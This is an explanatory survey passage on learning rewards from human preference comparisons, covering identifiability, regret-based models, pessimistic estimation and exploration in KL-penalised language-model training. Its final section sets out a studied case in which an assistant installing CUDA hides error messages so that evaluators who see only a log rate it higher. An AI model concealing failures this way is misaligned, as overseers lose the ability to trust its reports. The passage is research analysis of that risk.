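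A different offset can change the best answer to a single prompt. Suppose people compare A only with B, and C only with D, and they prefer A to B and C to D 73 percent of the time. The rewards are then 1 for A, 0 for B, 1 + k for C and k for D, where the offset k can be any number. C is best if k is positive, and A is best if k is negative. The comparisons rule out B and D, but further comparisons of the same pairs, however many, can't determine whether A or C is better.

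A fitting method will still return some value of k. Suppose people choose C over D 88 percent of the time, so their rewards differ by 2, and the method picks the smallest rewards that fit, as many do. It assigns 0.5 to A, −0.5 to B, 1 to C and −1 to D. The certainty-equivalent policy therefore picks C, because C beat D by more than A beat B. But C's margin may be larger only because D is a terrible answer. Rewards of 3, 2, 0 and −2 for A, B, C and D fit the comparisons equally well, and in that case C is 3 worse than A.

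Comparing any answer in one pair with any answer in the other would fix k. Suppose each answer is a dot, and a line joins any two answers that people compared. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) note in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that if the lines connect all the dots, only the overall level of the rewards remains undetermined. They take as their example the training of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which used rankings of several answers to each prompt. A full ranking connects all the answers in it.

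When only a few comparisons link two groups of options, the estimated gap between the groups has a large error. Suppose people compare A with B 1,000 times, C with D 1,000 times, and B with C only 10 times. If B and C are about equally good, the standard error of the estimated gap between A and C is about 0.64, nearly all of it from the 10 linking comparisons. Another 100,000 comparisons of A with B would barely reduce this error.

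The value of knowing k depends on its range. If k is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 2, choosing either A or C loses an average of 0.5 in reward compared with choosing when k is known. A learner that could still ask questions should give up as much as 0.5 in reward per decision to find out k exactly.

### Finish quickly or never finish

Many tasks consist of a series of steps, and in these tasks people compare short clips of behaviour instead of answers. The usual model adds up the rewards in each clip and applies Bradley-Terry to the two sums. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that comparing clips of equal length can leave the purpose of a task undetermined if the task can end early.

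Suppose a robot has to reach a goal five steps away, the episode ends when it arrives, and each step has a reward of −1. Now add 2 to the reward for each step.

| Behaviour | Total at −1 per step | Total at +1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, 5 steps | −5 | 5 |
| Detour, 9 steps | −9 | 9 |
| Wandering for 100 steps | −100 | 100 |

If each step earns a reward of −1, the robot should take the direct route, but if each step earns +1, it should never arrive. Yet both rewards predict an even split between any two clips of two steps, because each clip totals −2 under the first reward and 2 under the second. In general, adding c to the reward for every step adds c × n to the total for each clip of n steps, and these additions cancel when two clips of the same length are compared.

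A certainty-equivalent policy may therefore learn either task from the same comparisons. A mean-reward policy that weights the two rewards equally averages them to zero at each step, so arriving and wandering score the same.

The problem disappears if every episode lasts the same number of steps, because the constant then adds the same amount to every policy's total. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers so often force tasks to have a fixed length. Comparing clips of different lengths also removes the problem. Under −1 per step, 98 percent of people would choose the complete direct route over the complete detour, and under +1 per step only 2 percent would. In Knox and colleagues' experiments on tasks that could end early, the summed-reward model did very badly until they added a stopgap fix.

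### Gambles, shortcuts and patience

Knox and colleagues also prove that error-free choices between clips can leave the best policy undetermined. In one of their examples, a safe action yields 0, while a risky action is equally likely to bring a loss of 10 or a win. If the win is worth 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average and the robot should take it. If the win is worth 9, the average is −0.5 and it should not. In both cases, a person who compares outcomes without error prefers the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss.

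Bradley-Terry noise solves this in principle, since the frequency of errors depends on how much the win is worth, but it may not help much in practice. People would choose the safe outcome over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. A thousand comparisons would most likely contain no such choice in either case.

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to recover the strength of preferences from other signals, such as how long a person took to answer. Faster answers often indicate stronger preferences, but some people answer faster than others, so the method compares response times only within groups, for example among one person's answers. On simulated choices and response times, it matched the standard method's performance with 61 to 83 percent of the data.

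Error-free choices can also mislead when nothing is random. Suppose a shortcut finishes a task in one step with a reward of −2, and the long way takes two steps with the same reward as each other. People who compare single steps prefer a step of the long way to the shortcut whether that step's reward is −0.5 or −1.5. But the long way's total reward is −1 in the first case and −3 in the second, so it is better than the shortcut only in the first case. Knox and colleagues show how to construct a similar example for clips of any fixed length.

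Their remaining proof concerns the discount factor. Suppose a planner can have a reward of 5 now or 10 in two steps. The later reward is worth 8.1 now at a discount factor of 0.9, but only 3.6 at 0.6. Clips of a single step contain no delay, so it is impossible to infer the discount factor from choices between them, whether or not those choices are noisy. RLHF for language models usually treats a whole answer as one step. Not knowing the discount factor does no harm while each answer is a separate decision, but it would matter if a developer used the same reward to plan a conversation.

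### Judging decisions instead of adding rewards

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how good the decisions in a clip were. For each step, their model calculates how much lower the expected return is after the chosen action than after the best one. It adds these losses to get the clip's regret, then applies Bradley-Terry to the difference in regret between two clips.

In the task with a reward of −1 per step, a step towards the goal has zero regret. A step away has a regret of 2, because the robot wastes that step and needs another to come back. Two steps away therefore have a regret of 4, and the regret model predicts that people will prefer two steps towards the goal 98 percent of the time. The summed-reward model predicts an even split.

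Under the regret model, unlimited comparisons of all possible clips identify the set of optimal policies, with or without noise in the choices. The proof relies on a clip having zero regret only if every action in it is optimal. These clips rank above all others, so the ranking shows which actions are optimal in each state. Adding 2 to the reward at every step would make reaching the goal a mistake, so people would choose differently.

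This result depends on the assumption that people can already recognise an optimal decision. That may be reasonable for a short drive across a grid, but it means the person has in effect solved the planning problem before the learner starts. The result also depends on people seeing everything that matters in the clip, and evaluators with a partial view don't.

Identifying the optimal policies also doesn't make the reward safe to use in a changed environment. The reward affects regret only through how much worse each action is than the best one. At the junction where a robot could press "left" or "right", the goal reward and the button reward gave the same losses while the controls worked normally, so neither regret-based comparisons nor demonstrations could have distinguished them there.

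Knox and colleagues also tested both models on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who had learned the rules and rewards of a simulated delivery task. The regret model predicted the choices slightly better than summed rewards did. Its average error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to each choice, was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.69 for random guessing. The regret model therefore gave a typical choice a probability of about 57 percent, and summed rewards gave it about 54 percent.

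Both models led to nearly optimal policies when the samples of these choices were large enough, but the regret model did so more often with small samples. The researchers had collected part of the data to help the summed-reward model, which did worse without that data than a policy that moved at random.

### One comparison that decides the policy

Even when comparisons could identify the reward in principle, relying on the best-fitting reward can fail if the data include too few of the important comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example that has four answers and two features. To make it concrete, suppose one feature is an invented citation, with a true weight of −1, and the other is a friendly tone, with a true weight of 0.1.

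People compare the answer with both a friendly tone and a citation to the answer with only the citation, and they do this n − 1 times. These comparisons measure the value of the friendly tone. They compare the answer with only the citation to the answer with neither feature once, and this is the only evidence about the value of the citation.

The person making the single comparison has a 27 percent chance of preferring the invented citation. If they do, maximum likelihood gives the citation the largest weight the modeller's limits allow, because nothing else in the data counts against it. The table shows the result for n = 10,001 if the limit is 1.5 in either direction and the estimate for tone is exactly right. The last column gives each answer's lowest plausible reward, using a range of 0.06 to 0.14 for tone and the full −1.5 to 1.5 for the citation.

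| Answer | True reward | Best-fitting reward | Lowest plausible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation and friendly tone | −0.9 | 1.6 | −1.44 |
| Citation only | −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friendly tone only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

When the certainty-equivalent policy chooses the friendly answer with the invented citation, it loses 1 compared with the best answer. Zhu and colleagues conclude that its expected loss is at least 0.1 for any n above 1, however large, though their proof argues this for n above 500. For large n the expected loss is close to 0.27, because the policy chooses that answer with a probability of 27 percent and loses 1 when it does.

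This failure comes from thin coverage, not from ambiguity that would remain with infinite data. As n grows, people make more comparisons about tone but still only one about the citation. If 1 percent of the comparisons were about the citation, a data set of 10,000 would include about 100 of them. The standard error of the citation's weight would then be about 0.23, small enough to show that the weight is negative, and the certainty-equivalent policy would choose correctly. In the example with two unconnected pairs, increasing every number in the data set a hundredfold would not remove the ambiguity.

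### How the pessimistic estimate works

Zhu and colleagues' alternative, pessimistic maximum likelihood, chooses the policy with the best worst case among the plausible rewards. It first fits the weights as usual. It then forms a confidence set, which contains all the weights close enough to the fitted ones given how well the data cover each feature. For each policy, it finds the lowest value that any weights in the set would give, and it picks the policy for which this value is highest. In symbols, the pessimistic value of a policy is

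(φ − v) · θ − f × ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ − v)‖,

where θ is the fitted weights, φ is the average features of the policy's answers, and v is the features of a baseline answer. Σ measures coverage, by averaging the products of the feature differences in the compared pairs, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The factor f sets the size of the confidence set and shrinks as 1/√n. The first term is therefore the estimated advantage over the baseline, and the second is a penalty for poor coverage.

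The baseline is the answer with neither feature. For the answer with only a friendly tone, the coverage term is close to 1, so the penalty shrinks to zero as n grows. For the answer with only the citation, the coverage term grows as √n. This cancels the decrease in f, so the penalty stays the same size however much data there is about tone. The pessimistic policy chooses the answer whose lowest plausible reward is highest, which in the table is the friendly answer without the citation.

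Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this policy's loss in their example is at most of order 1/√n. The policy can still make a small mistake with less data. If n is about 100, the plausible range for tone is about −0.3 to 0.5, so the policy chooses the answer with neither feature and its loss is 0.1.

More generally, the loss is at most a constant times f times the coverage term for the best policy. The data therefore only have to cover the difference between the best answer and the baseline, not every answer. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case over problems with a given level of coverage.

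The baseline doesn't affect the certainty-equivalent policy, but it can determine which answer the pessimistic policy chooses. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as the baseline. Here that would be the answer with only the citation, which appears in every comparison. The data cover the difference between this answer and the one that also has a friendly tone, but hardly cover how it differs from either honest answer. If the penalty is large, the pessimistic policy therefore chooses an answer with an invented citation, whatever the result of the single comparison. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the bound also stops shrinking.

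Pessimism always produces a choice, but with the two unconnected pairs that choice also depends on the baseline. With B as the baseline, the policy chooses A, whose advantage over B is known. With D as the baseline, it chooses C.

Pessimism also has a drawback when the data cover the best answer poorly. If the citation's true weight is reversed to +1, perhaps because the citations are real, the pessimistic policy still avoids citations and loses 1 every time. The certainty-equivalent policy follows the single comparison, which is now right 73 percent of the time, and loses 0.27 on average. So the theorem favours pessimism only where the data cover the best answer well. A designer with good reason to think that invented citations are bad can express that knowledge as a prior.

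Averaging doesn't avoid the original mistake if the prior is neutral. If the prior on the citation's weight is uniform between −1.5 and 1.5, the unlucky comparison raises the mean weight to about 0.34, so the mean-reward policy also chooses the citation. Following one person's choice is better than ignoring it on average over that prior, but choosing the citation is wrong when the true weight is −1.

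The confidence set is usually too hard to compute for neural networks. Zhu and colleagues point to approximations, including penalising a language model for moving far from its original behaviour. This penalty is already common practice, and they argue that their analysis gives a reason for it. With such a penalty, and under further conditions, even a greedy learner can have guarantees on fixed data.

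### Reward models that pass the same test

Developers usually judge a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons outside its training data. This test can miss an error like the one about citations. Suppose two models give tone the same weight, but one gives the citation a weight of 1.5 and the other gives it −1.5. In a test of 1,000 new comparisons drawn in the same proportions as the original 10,001, there is about a 90 percent chance that none involves the citation. In that case, the two models would get identical scores, even though only one leads to a policy that invents citations.

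In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien and colleagues found this kind of failure in simulated control tasks. Their learned rewards had very low error on test comparisons but led to poor policies. Optimising a learned reward took the policy into situations outside the training data, where the learned reward was high and the true reward low. Irrelevant features that correlated with people's choices made this worse, as did noise in the choices.

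Eisenstein and colleagues reported a similar result for language models in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Reward models that performed about equally well on familiar data gave very different scores when used to train a language model or select its answers, and optimising one reward model's score did not necessarily raise another's. Combining several reward models helped, especially if they had been pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned separately, but it didn't remove the problem because the models sometimes shared errors. Disagreement between reward models is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that their scores are right, since models with similar training may extrapolate in the same way where data is missing.

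Two reward models can rank every pair of outcomes the same way and still lead to different actions, as in the gamble with a win worth 9 or 11.

Kaufmann and colleagues therefore propose measuring how well a model predicts the sizes of the gaps, separately from its accuracy. Their measure, the Pearson Distance Correlation, is the correlation between the true and predicted gaps across pairs of outcomes. It equals 1 when the predicted gaps are right up to a common scale, and 0 when the model has learned nothing about them. In tests on artificial data, it stayed at its best value when they reversed some preferences but kept the gap sizes, and it fell as they shuffled the sizes. Developers can't calculate it exactly for real people, whose true rewards are unknown, so it is mainly useful for testing methods in simulation.

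### A reward that is accurate everywhere

One response to these failures is to collect enough comparisons to make the reward accurate in every situation, including those that the trained policy never reaches. In *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) study how many comparisons this takes. They point out that finding a good policy requires an accurate reward only in the situations that policy reaches, and usually takes fewer comparisons. The extra accuracy matters if the reward has to work in a changed environment or for a different robot.

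The analysis covers tasks with a fixed number of steps, where each step has its own reward for every combination of a state and an action. With 5 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, there are 25 combinations per step. If people choose without error and the learner has to fix its comparisons in advance, it needs 1,500 of them in the worst case, one for each pair of combinations at each step. Two combinations that are adjacent in a person's ranking can be ordered only by comparing them directly, and any pair could be adjacent.

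A learner that chooses each question based on the previous answers can sort the combinations instead. If earlier answers show that one combination beats a second and the second beats a third, the learner doesn't have to compare the first with the third. Sorting 25 items takes at least 84 comparisons in the worst case, so five steps take at least 420.

Leaving out a single necessary comparison can make the error in the learned reward as large as the whole range of possible rewards. Without that comparison, the learner can't tell which of two courses of action is better, and in the worst case one of them has all the reward. This error doesn't necessarily affect behaviour. If both courses of action are far worse than a third, the learner will choose the third anyway, and the ambiguity is harmless until a change in the environment removes that option.

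When choices follow Bradley-Terry, the gaps in value between options become identifiable, and the best questions have the least predictable answers. Suppose three options are worth 0, 2 and 4. To estimate the gap between the first and the last, a learner can compare them directly n times, or compare each with the middle option n/2 times. The variance of the estimate is about 57/n with direct comparisons and 38/n with the middle option. Direct comparisons do worse because people choose the last option over the first about 98 percent of the time, so the estimate depends on rare reversals. Drago and colleagues show that the ideal questions form a chain in which each option is compared with the next best one. They see this as a possible drawback of the Bradley-Terry model, because one would expect a clear preference to be more informative than a mild one.

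The learner doesn't know the order of the options at the start, so it can't yet pick the ideal questions. Drago and colleagues' algorithm first asks all the candidate questions in rotation and drops those that are very unlikely to belong to a nearly ideal chain. It then repeats the questions in the best remaining chain until the estimates are accurate enough. In one simulation, accepting a less perfect chain cut the first phase from about 4,300 rounds to 342. The least informative question in the final chain was hardly less informative than before. At the first step, for example, the variance of its answers fell only from 0.243 to 0.241, out of a maximum of 0.25.

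In simulations, choosing good policies required much less accurate rewards than the algorithm is designed to guarantee. In environments with 3 states, 3 actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Drago and colleagues let the permitted error in the reward rise to 7.5, which is no restriction. The resulting policies still earned 3.572 on average, compared with 3.576 for the optimal policy. Even at this loosest setting, the algorithm had asked enough questions to choose well. The simulations measure each policy only in the environment it was planned for, so they don't test whether more accurate rewards transfer better. The theory also assumes that the learner can show people any course of action, including those that would be impractical or impossible to produce in a real environment.

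## Language models that collect comparisons on their own answers

A language model in training can keep writing new answers for people to compare, unlike a learner with a fixed set of comparisons. In online preference learning, the developer updates the model after each batch of comparisons and collects new ones on the updated model's answers. Certainty equivalence could trap the shop and the controller, but it does well here, mainly because a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

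### One round of the loop

The starting point is the reference model, usually a language model that developers have already trained to imitate good answers. For each prompt x, it gives each answer a a probability π0(a|x). The developer looks for a policy π that maximises

average reward − (1/η) × KL(π, π0).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(a|x) / π0(a|x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero if the policy equals the reference model, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model rarely gives. A larger η weakens the penalty. Training on preferences often erodes abilities that a model acquired earlier. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) write in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that developers use the penalty to limit this damage.

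For any reward r, the best policy under this goal tilts the reference model towards answers with high rewards:

π(a|x) = π0(a|x) × exp(η × r(x, a)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers.

| Answer | Reference model | Reward | Tilted policy, η = 1 | Tilted policy, η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.2 | 49% | 8% |
| B | 30% | 0.5 | 33% | 18% |
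| C | 10% | 1 | 18% | 74% |

At η = 5, a policy that always gave C would score 0.54, which is its average reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.46. The tilted policy scores 0.60.

In each round, the developer fits a reward to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood, shifts the original reference model toward answers with higher fitted reward, samples answers to a new prompt, and asks a person to compare them. This policy is certainty-equivalent, or greedy, but it still explores because it samples its answers at random.

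### Why no answer disappears

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, exp(η × r) lies between 1 and exp(η), and so does Z(x), which is an average of such numbers. The tilted policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(η × r) / Z(x), which therefore lies between exp(−η) and exp(η). This holds for any reward the developer might fit, even a wrong one.

Suppose the fitted reward for C is 0 instead of 1, with η = 5. The policy then still gives C 1.9 percent of the time, or about once in 54 answers. The estimate predicts that people will choose C over A 45 percent of the time, but they do so 69 percent of the time, so further comparisons provide evidence against the estimate. A wrong estimate therefore can't stop the policy from producing the evidence that corrects it, unlike in the shop example, where the shop settled on a price of 3 and never saw a sale at 5.

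### Logarithmic regret without planned exploration

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, turn this bound into a guarantee. Their algorithm draws one answer from the current tilted policy and the other from the reference model. They measure regret on the penalised goal, so the benchmark is the policy obtained by tilting with the true reward. With high probability, the total regret after T rounds is at most a constant times

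exp(η) × d × log(N × T / δ),

where N is the number of candidate rewards and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The eluder dimension d measures, roughly, how often a new comparison can still surprise a learner that has fitted all the earlier ones.

The total loss grows logarithmically for two reasons. First, the loss in each round is roughly proportional to the square of the error in the reward. Take two answers that the reference model gives equally often, with rewards of 1 and 0, and let η be 1. If the learner estimates the gap between them as 0.5, it loses 0.028 per round on the penalised goal. If it estimates 0.75, which halves the error, it loses 0.0066, about a quarter as much. Second, the comparisons keep covering both answers, so the squared error falls roughly as 1/t after t rounds. The total loss over T rounds therefore grows roughly in proportion to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T,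 which grows as log T.

The language model has the second property because its best policy is random. The seller lacked this property, so its regret was usually of order √T at best.

Wu and colleagues also prove that a greedy learner with a fixed set of comparisons needs on the order of 1/ε of them to bring the loss below ε. Earlier results for unpenalised goals require on the order of 1/ε². The data have to cover the answers of only one policy, the reference model, because every policy that could be optimal stays within a factor of exp(η) of it. The bound is proportional to a coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio between how often the reference model would produce a pair of answers and how often the data contain that pair. In the earlier example with invented citations, the answer that had only a friendly tone never appeared in the data. If the reference model can give that answer,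 the coefficient is infinite and the theorem provides no guarantee.

In simulations with six possible answers per prompt and η = 1, regret grew at very similar rates under the greedy method and under optimistic methods, which favour answers whose value is still uncertain. The greedy method's total regret was slightly higher. Planned exploration gained little in this small problem with a strong penalty.

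### Settling the top answer first

Some systems generate several answers and use the reward model only to pick the best one, so their developers may not need the whole tilted policy. For this use, *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) measures "temperature-zero regret", the reward lost by choosing the answer that the fitted reward ranks highest instead of the truly best one.

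In the example with two answers, any positive estimate of the gap ranks the right answer first, so the learner that estimates a gap of 0.5 already has zero top-answer regret. But it gives that answer 62 percent of the time, while the ideal tilted policy gives it 73 percent of the time, so the learner still has regret on the penalised goal. That regret falls to zero only when every probability is right, so further comparisons continue to refine the policy after the top answer is settled.

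Kang proves that the greedy loop's total top-answer regret stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds it runs, when the learner draws all the answers in a comparison from its current policy. The proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, and it requires two other conditions. First, the set of candidate rewards must be compact, which roughly means that a finite list can approximate it as closely as desired, and each reward must vary continuously across answers. Second, the best answer must score higher than the second best by at least a fixed amount, for practically every prompt and under every candidate reward.

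Under these conditions, any candidate reward that causes top-answer regret causes at least a fixed amount of it. Such a candidate also predicts comparisons worse than the true reward by at least a fixed margin, and the chance that it still fits best falls exponentially as comparisons accumulate. The sum of these chances over all future rounds is finite, and so is the total regret. The same reasoning shows that, with a fixed set of comparisons drawn from the reference model, on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons are enough to bring the expected top-answer regret below ε.

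The guarantee depends heavily on the minimum gap. If the best two answers differ in reward by 0.01, people choose the better one 50.25 percent of the time, and it takes about 160,000 direct comparisons before that difference is twice its standard error. Choosing the worse one would lower the reward by only 0.01, but the guarantee no longer applies. Kang argues that people may not reliably notice such small differences, and interprets the minimum gap as a separation between the answers the model can realistically give.

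Kang's simulation suggests that the condition is demanding. It generated random problems until one had a gap of at least 0.2 for all 20,000 possible prompts, which took 47 tries. On that problem, with η at 1, 2 and 3, average top-answer regret fell almost to zero well before round 100, and its total levelled off. In a separate test on fixed data, an exponential curve fitted the decline between 100 and 1,000 comparisons better than a curve proportional to 1/n. The candidate rewards included one that ties all the answers, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but does not meet all its conditions.

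Neither measure counts what people receive while the model is learning. In the two-answer example, even the ideal tilted policy gives the worse answer 27 percent of the time, so its average reward per prompt is 0.27 lower than if it always gave the better one. Regret against the best answer therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The penalised measure leaves out this regret because it treats the randomness as part of the goal, and Kang's leaves it out because it scores only the top-ranked answer, not the answers sampled for comparison.

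### What a weaker penalty does to the guarantees

The factor exp(η) in the regret bound rises steeply as the penalty weakens. The last column of the table below applies Wu and colleagues' formula for fixed data. It assumes 1,000 candidate rewards, a 5 percent chance of failure, and data that match the reference model's answers exactly.

| η | exp(η) | Comparisons that guarantee a loss below 0.1 |
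|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 12,000 |
| 5 | 148 | 178 million |
| 10 | 22,026 | 7.8 trillion |

The proof shows that these amounts are sufficient, but a learner may need far less. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the factor is necessary. Still, at η = 10 the theorem gives a developer no practical assurance, even though the regret is formally logarithmic.

Kang's limit on total regret has the same weakness. If rewards lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the limit contains a factor of exp(4η), which is 55 at η = 1 and about 490 million at η = 5. Total regret could stay below a limit that large and still be growing at the end of any real training run.

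Zhao and colleagues had already proved logarithmic regret with an optimistic algorithm. It adds a bonus to each answer's estimated reward, larger for answers the learner has less data about, and tilts the reference model by the sum. Its bound is proportional to η instead of exp(η), so raising η from 1 to 10 multiplies it by 10 and the greedy bound by about 8,000. Comparing the two bounds isn't quite fair, because their learner observes a noisy numerical reward for each answer, while the greedy learner observes only which of two answers a person prefers. Zhao and colleagues say their results extend readily to comparisons, and note that an earlier bound for comparisons has an extra factor of exp(η). The greedy method is much easier to run, since calculating the bonus can take a great deal of computation for a large model.

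The range of the rewards matters as much as η. With rewards between 0 and 1, the Bradley-Terry model can't represent a person who chooses the better answer more than 73 percent of the time. For a question with a correct answer, people might choose it 99 percent of the time, which requires a reward gap of about 4.6. The tilt then depends on 4.6 × η, and at η = 5 the bounding factor is about 9.5 billion, compared with 148 for a gap of 1.

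### A good answer that the model almost never gives

An answer whose probability never reaches zero may still be too rare to be sampled. Suppose the reference model gives an ordinary answer with a reward of 0 nearly every time, and an excellent one with a reward of 1 only once in 22,026 answers. With η = 20, the excellent answer's tilt is exp(20), about 485 million, so the ideal policy gives it 99.995 percent of the time. A policy that stays at the reference model scores 0.5 less per round than the ideal policy on the penalised goal.

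With two samples per round, the loop takes about 11,000 rounds on average to produce the excellent answer for the first time. Until then, every round compares two copies of the ordinary answer. If the fitted reward gives untested answers the same value as the ordinary one, the policy doesn't change, and it loses about 5,500 in total over those rounds.

As with the invented citation, the first comparison can go wrong, and maximum likelihood then gives the excellent answer the lowest permitted reward. Its probability under the tilted policy falls to about one in 10 trillion. A loop that draws both answers from the current policy, as Kang's does, is very unlikely ever to draw it again. Wu and colleagues' algorithm still draws its second answer from the reference model, so it draws the excellent answer again after about 22,000 rounds on average.

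Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this kind of failure can happen with only two possible answers. They study online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Kang shows that, with exact optimisation, this produces the same policies as fitting a reward model first. For any η above about 11.5, there is a reference model for which, with constant probability, every policy in the first ½ × exp(η/8) rounds is at least 1/8 below the best achievable value of the penalised goal. This is about 260 rounds at η = 50 and 134,000 at η = 100. The method therefore does have some exponential dependence on η, although the exponent is much smaller than in the upper bounds.

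Xie and colleagues' remedy, XPO, changes one line of DPO. In each round, it draws one answer from the current policy and one from the reference model. When it refits the policy, it adds a term that rewards giving low probability to the answers drawn from the reference model. This moves probability towards answers the reference model seldom gives, unless the comparisons count against them. Xie and colleagues prove that XPO approaches the best policy even if the reference model covers the good answers poorly, provided the problem meets certain conditions on how hard it is to explore. In a small first experiment, XPO matched DPO methods that don't explore in this way, while using significantly less preference data.

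In the example, an optimistic learner would assume that the untested answer has a reward of 1 and try it almost at once. But if there were a million rare answers with unrelated rewards, the learner would have to test them one by one. Optimism saves time only if the reward model can learn about many answers from a few, which the eluder dimension d is meant to measure.

Later work has looked for more efficient ways to explore. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) starts from the same concern, that sampling from the policy may never produce the best answer if the policy gives it a small probability. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) changes which answers people compare and proves a regret bound that is polynomial in the problem's parameters. *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration*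 presents an algorithm for which the number of comparisons needed grows only polynomially with the range of the rewards. For all earlier online algorithms, with or without deliberate exploration, this number grows exponentially, which makes them inefficient for questions with objectively correct answers.

The largest reported gain comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters at Google DeepMind, choosing which answers to compare with a reward model that also estimates its uncertainty. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the Gemma model matched one trained offline on 200,000. By extrapolation, they expect the gain to reach a factor of 1,000 with a million comparisons. The reported gain also reflects changes other than exploration, including frequent updates and a small adjustment that stops performance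 from collapsing during training.

Their system differs from the one in the greedy proofs in two relevant ways. Its penalty is relative to a moving average of the model's recent parameters rather than a fixed reference model, so small permitted changes can add up to a large one. When it collects comparisons, the model also chooses each successive piece of text from its five most likely options, so many answers have zero probability and can never be sampled.

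### What the proofs assume about people

All these results assume that people's choices follow a fixed law. For a given prompt and pair of answers, the probability of preferring the first doesn't change over time or depend on earlier comparisons. The learner's set of candidate laws must contain the true one. The prompts must also arrive independently of the model's answers, which rules out conversations in which an answer affects the next question.

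Kang's main results and most of the work on exploration also assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model or a close variant. A more general version of Wu and colleagues' analysis allows any preference probability for each pair, so people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward function can represent such a cycle, so they replace the best policy with an equilibrium of a game between two policies, each optimized to produce the preferred answer while staying close to the reference model. The greedy method again has logarithmic regret, whereas the previous result implied regret of order √T. But for fixed data the bound now contains exp(8η), which is about 3,000 even at η = 1.

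Neither version identifies which people prefer which answers. If half the people choose A over B 88 percent of the time and the other half choose B over A equally often, the total is an even split, the same as if everyone were indifferent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), cites a result that pairwise comparisons can't reveal such hidden types and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. This ambiguity matters if the model could adapt to each person, but not if it must use one policy for everyone and the only goal is to satisfy the average preference.

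In the largest experiment, Asghari and colleagues simulated every choice, so it doesn't test these assumptions on people. They scored answers with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, then turned the scores into choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. They also used this simulator to evaluate the final models. Their results therefore show how quickly a learner can find answers that the simulator scores highly when the simulated choices contain exactly the kind of errors that the learner's model assumes.

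### Harmless under the penalty, but not to the person

Suppose a useful answer has a reward of 1 and the ordinary answer has a reward of 0, but the reference model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of giving the useful one. At η = 10, the ideal tilted policy gives the useful answer about twice in 100 million answers. A learner that never discovers the useful answer loses about 0.000000002 per prompt on the penalised goal, so by that measure the ambiguity about that answer's reward is harmless.

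The person who asked the question loses a reward of 1, and their preferences don't favour answers that the reference model was already likely to give. If the developer raises η above about 28, the policy that maximises the penalised goal gives the useful answer more than half the probability, and not knowing that answer's reward becomes a serious failure. The person and the data are unchanged, so whether this ambiguity counts as harmless or harmful depends on the developer's choice of η.

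If the reference model gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, no setting will let the trained model produce it, because any positive probability would make the penalty infinite. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the reward implied by DPO is undefined for such an answer and unreliable where the reference model's probability is very small.

A developer may still have good reason to ignore rare answers, because a reward model trained on common answers may overrate strange ones. The penalty limits the damage in much the same way as pessimism does. But that decision rests on a judgment about how far to trust the reward model, and comparisons among the reference model's usual answers can't show what the person would have thought of the rare ones.

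## People who see only part of the outcome or reason in unknown ways

The guarantees for comparisons assumed that the learner has an at least roughly correct model of how people's choices depend on what they want. But people who judge an assistant's work may not see all of it, may overlook some differences between answers, or may reason badly in ways nobody has described. The learner then has to infer both the reward and the link between reward and choice, often from the same data.

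### Judging an installation by its log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with people who choose sensibly but see only part of what an assistant did. If people see everything and choose according to Bradley-Terry, unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of every attempt up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. People with a partial view have to guess what happened, so they work out the average total reward for each attempt given their beliefs and apply Bradley-Terry to those averages. But a standard learner treats their choices as judgments of what actually happened.

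In the paper's main example, an assistant installs a graphics driver. It can then stop, try to install CUDA (software for running programs on graphics cards) with normal logging, or try to install it with error messages hidden. The evaluators see only a log. The driver alone is worth 1. A successful CUDA installation brings the total to 11, a logged failure to −4, and a hidden failure to −5, because people dislike hidden errors. Half of all attempts succeed.

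If the driver appears in the log but CUDA does not, the assistant either stopped or hid a failure. Evaluators who think the two are equally likely value that log at −2, the average of 1 and −5.

| After installing the driver | True average | Average as evaluators see it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

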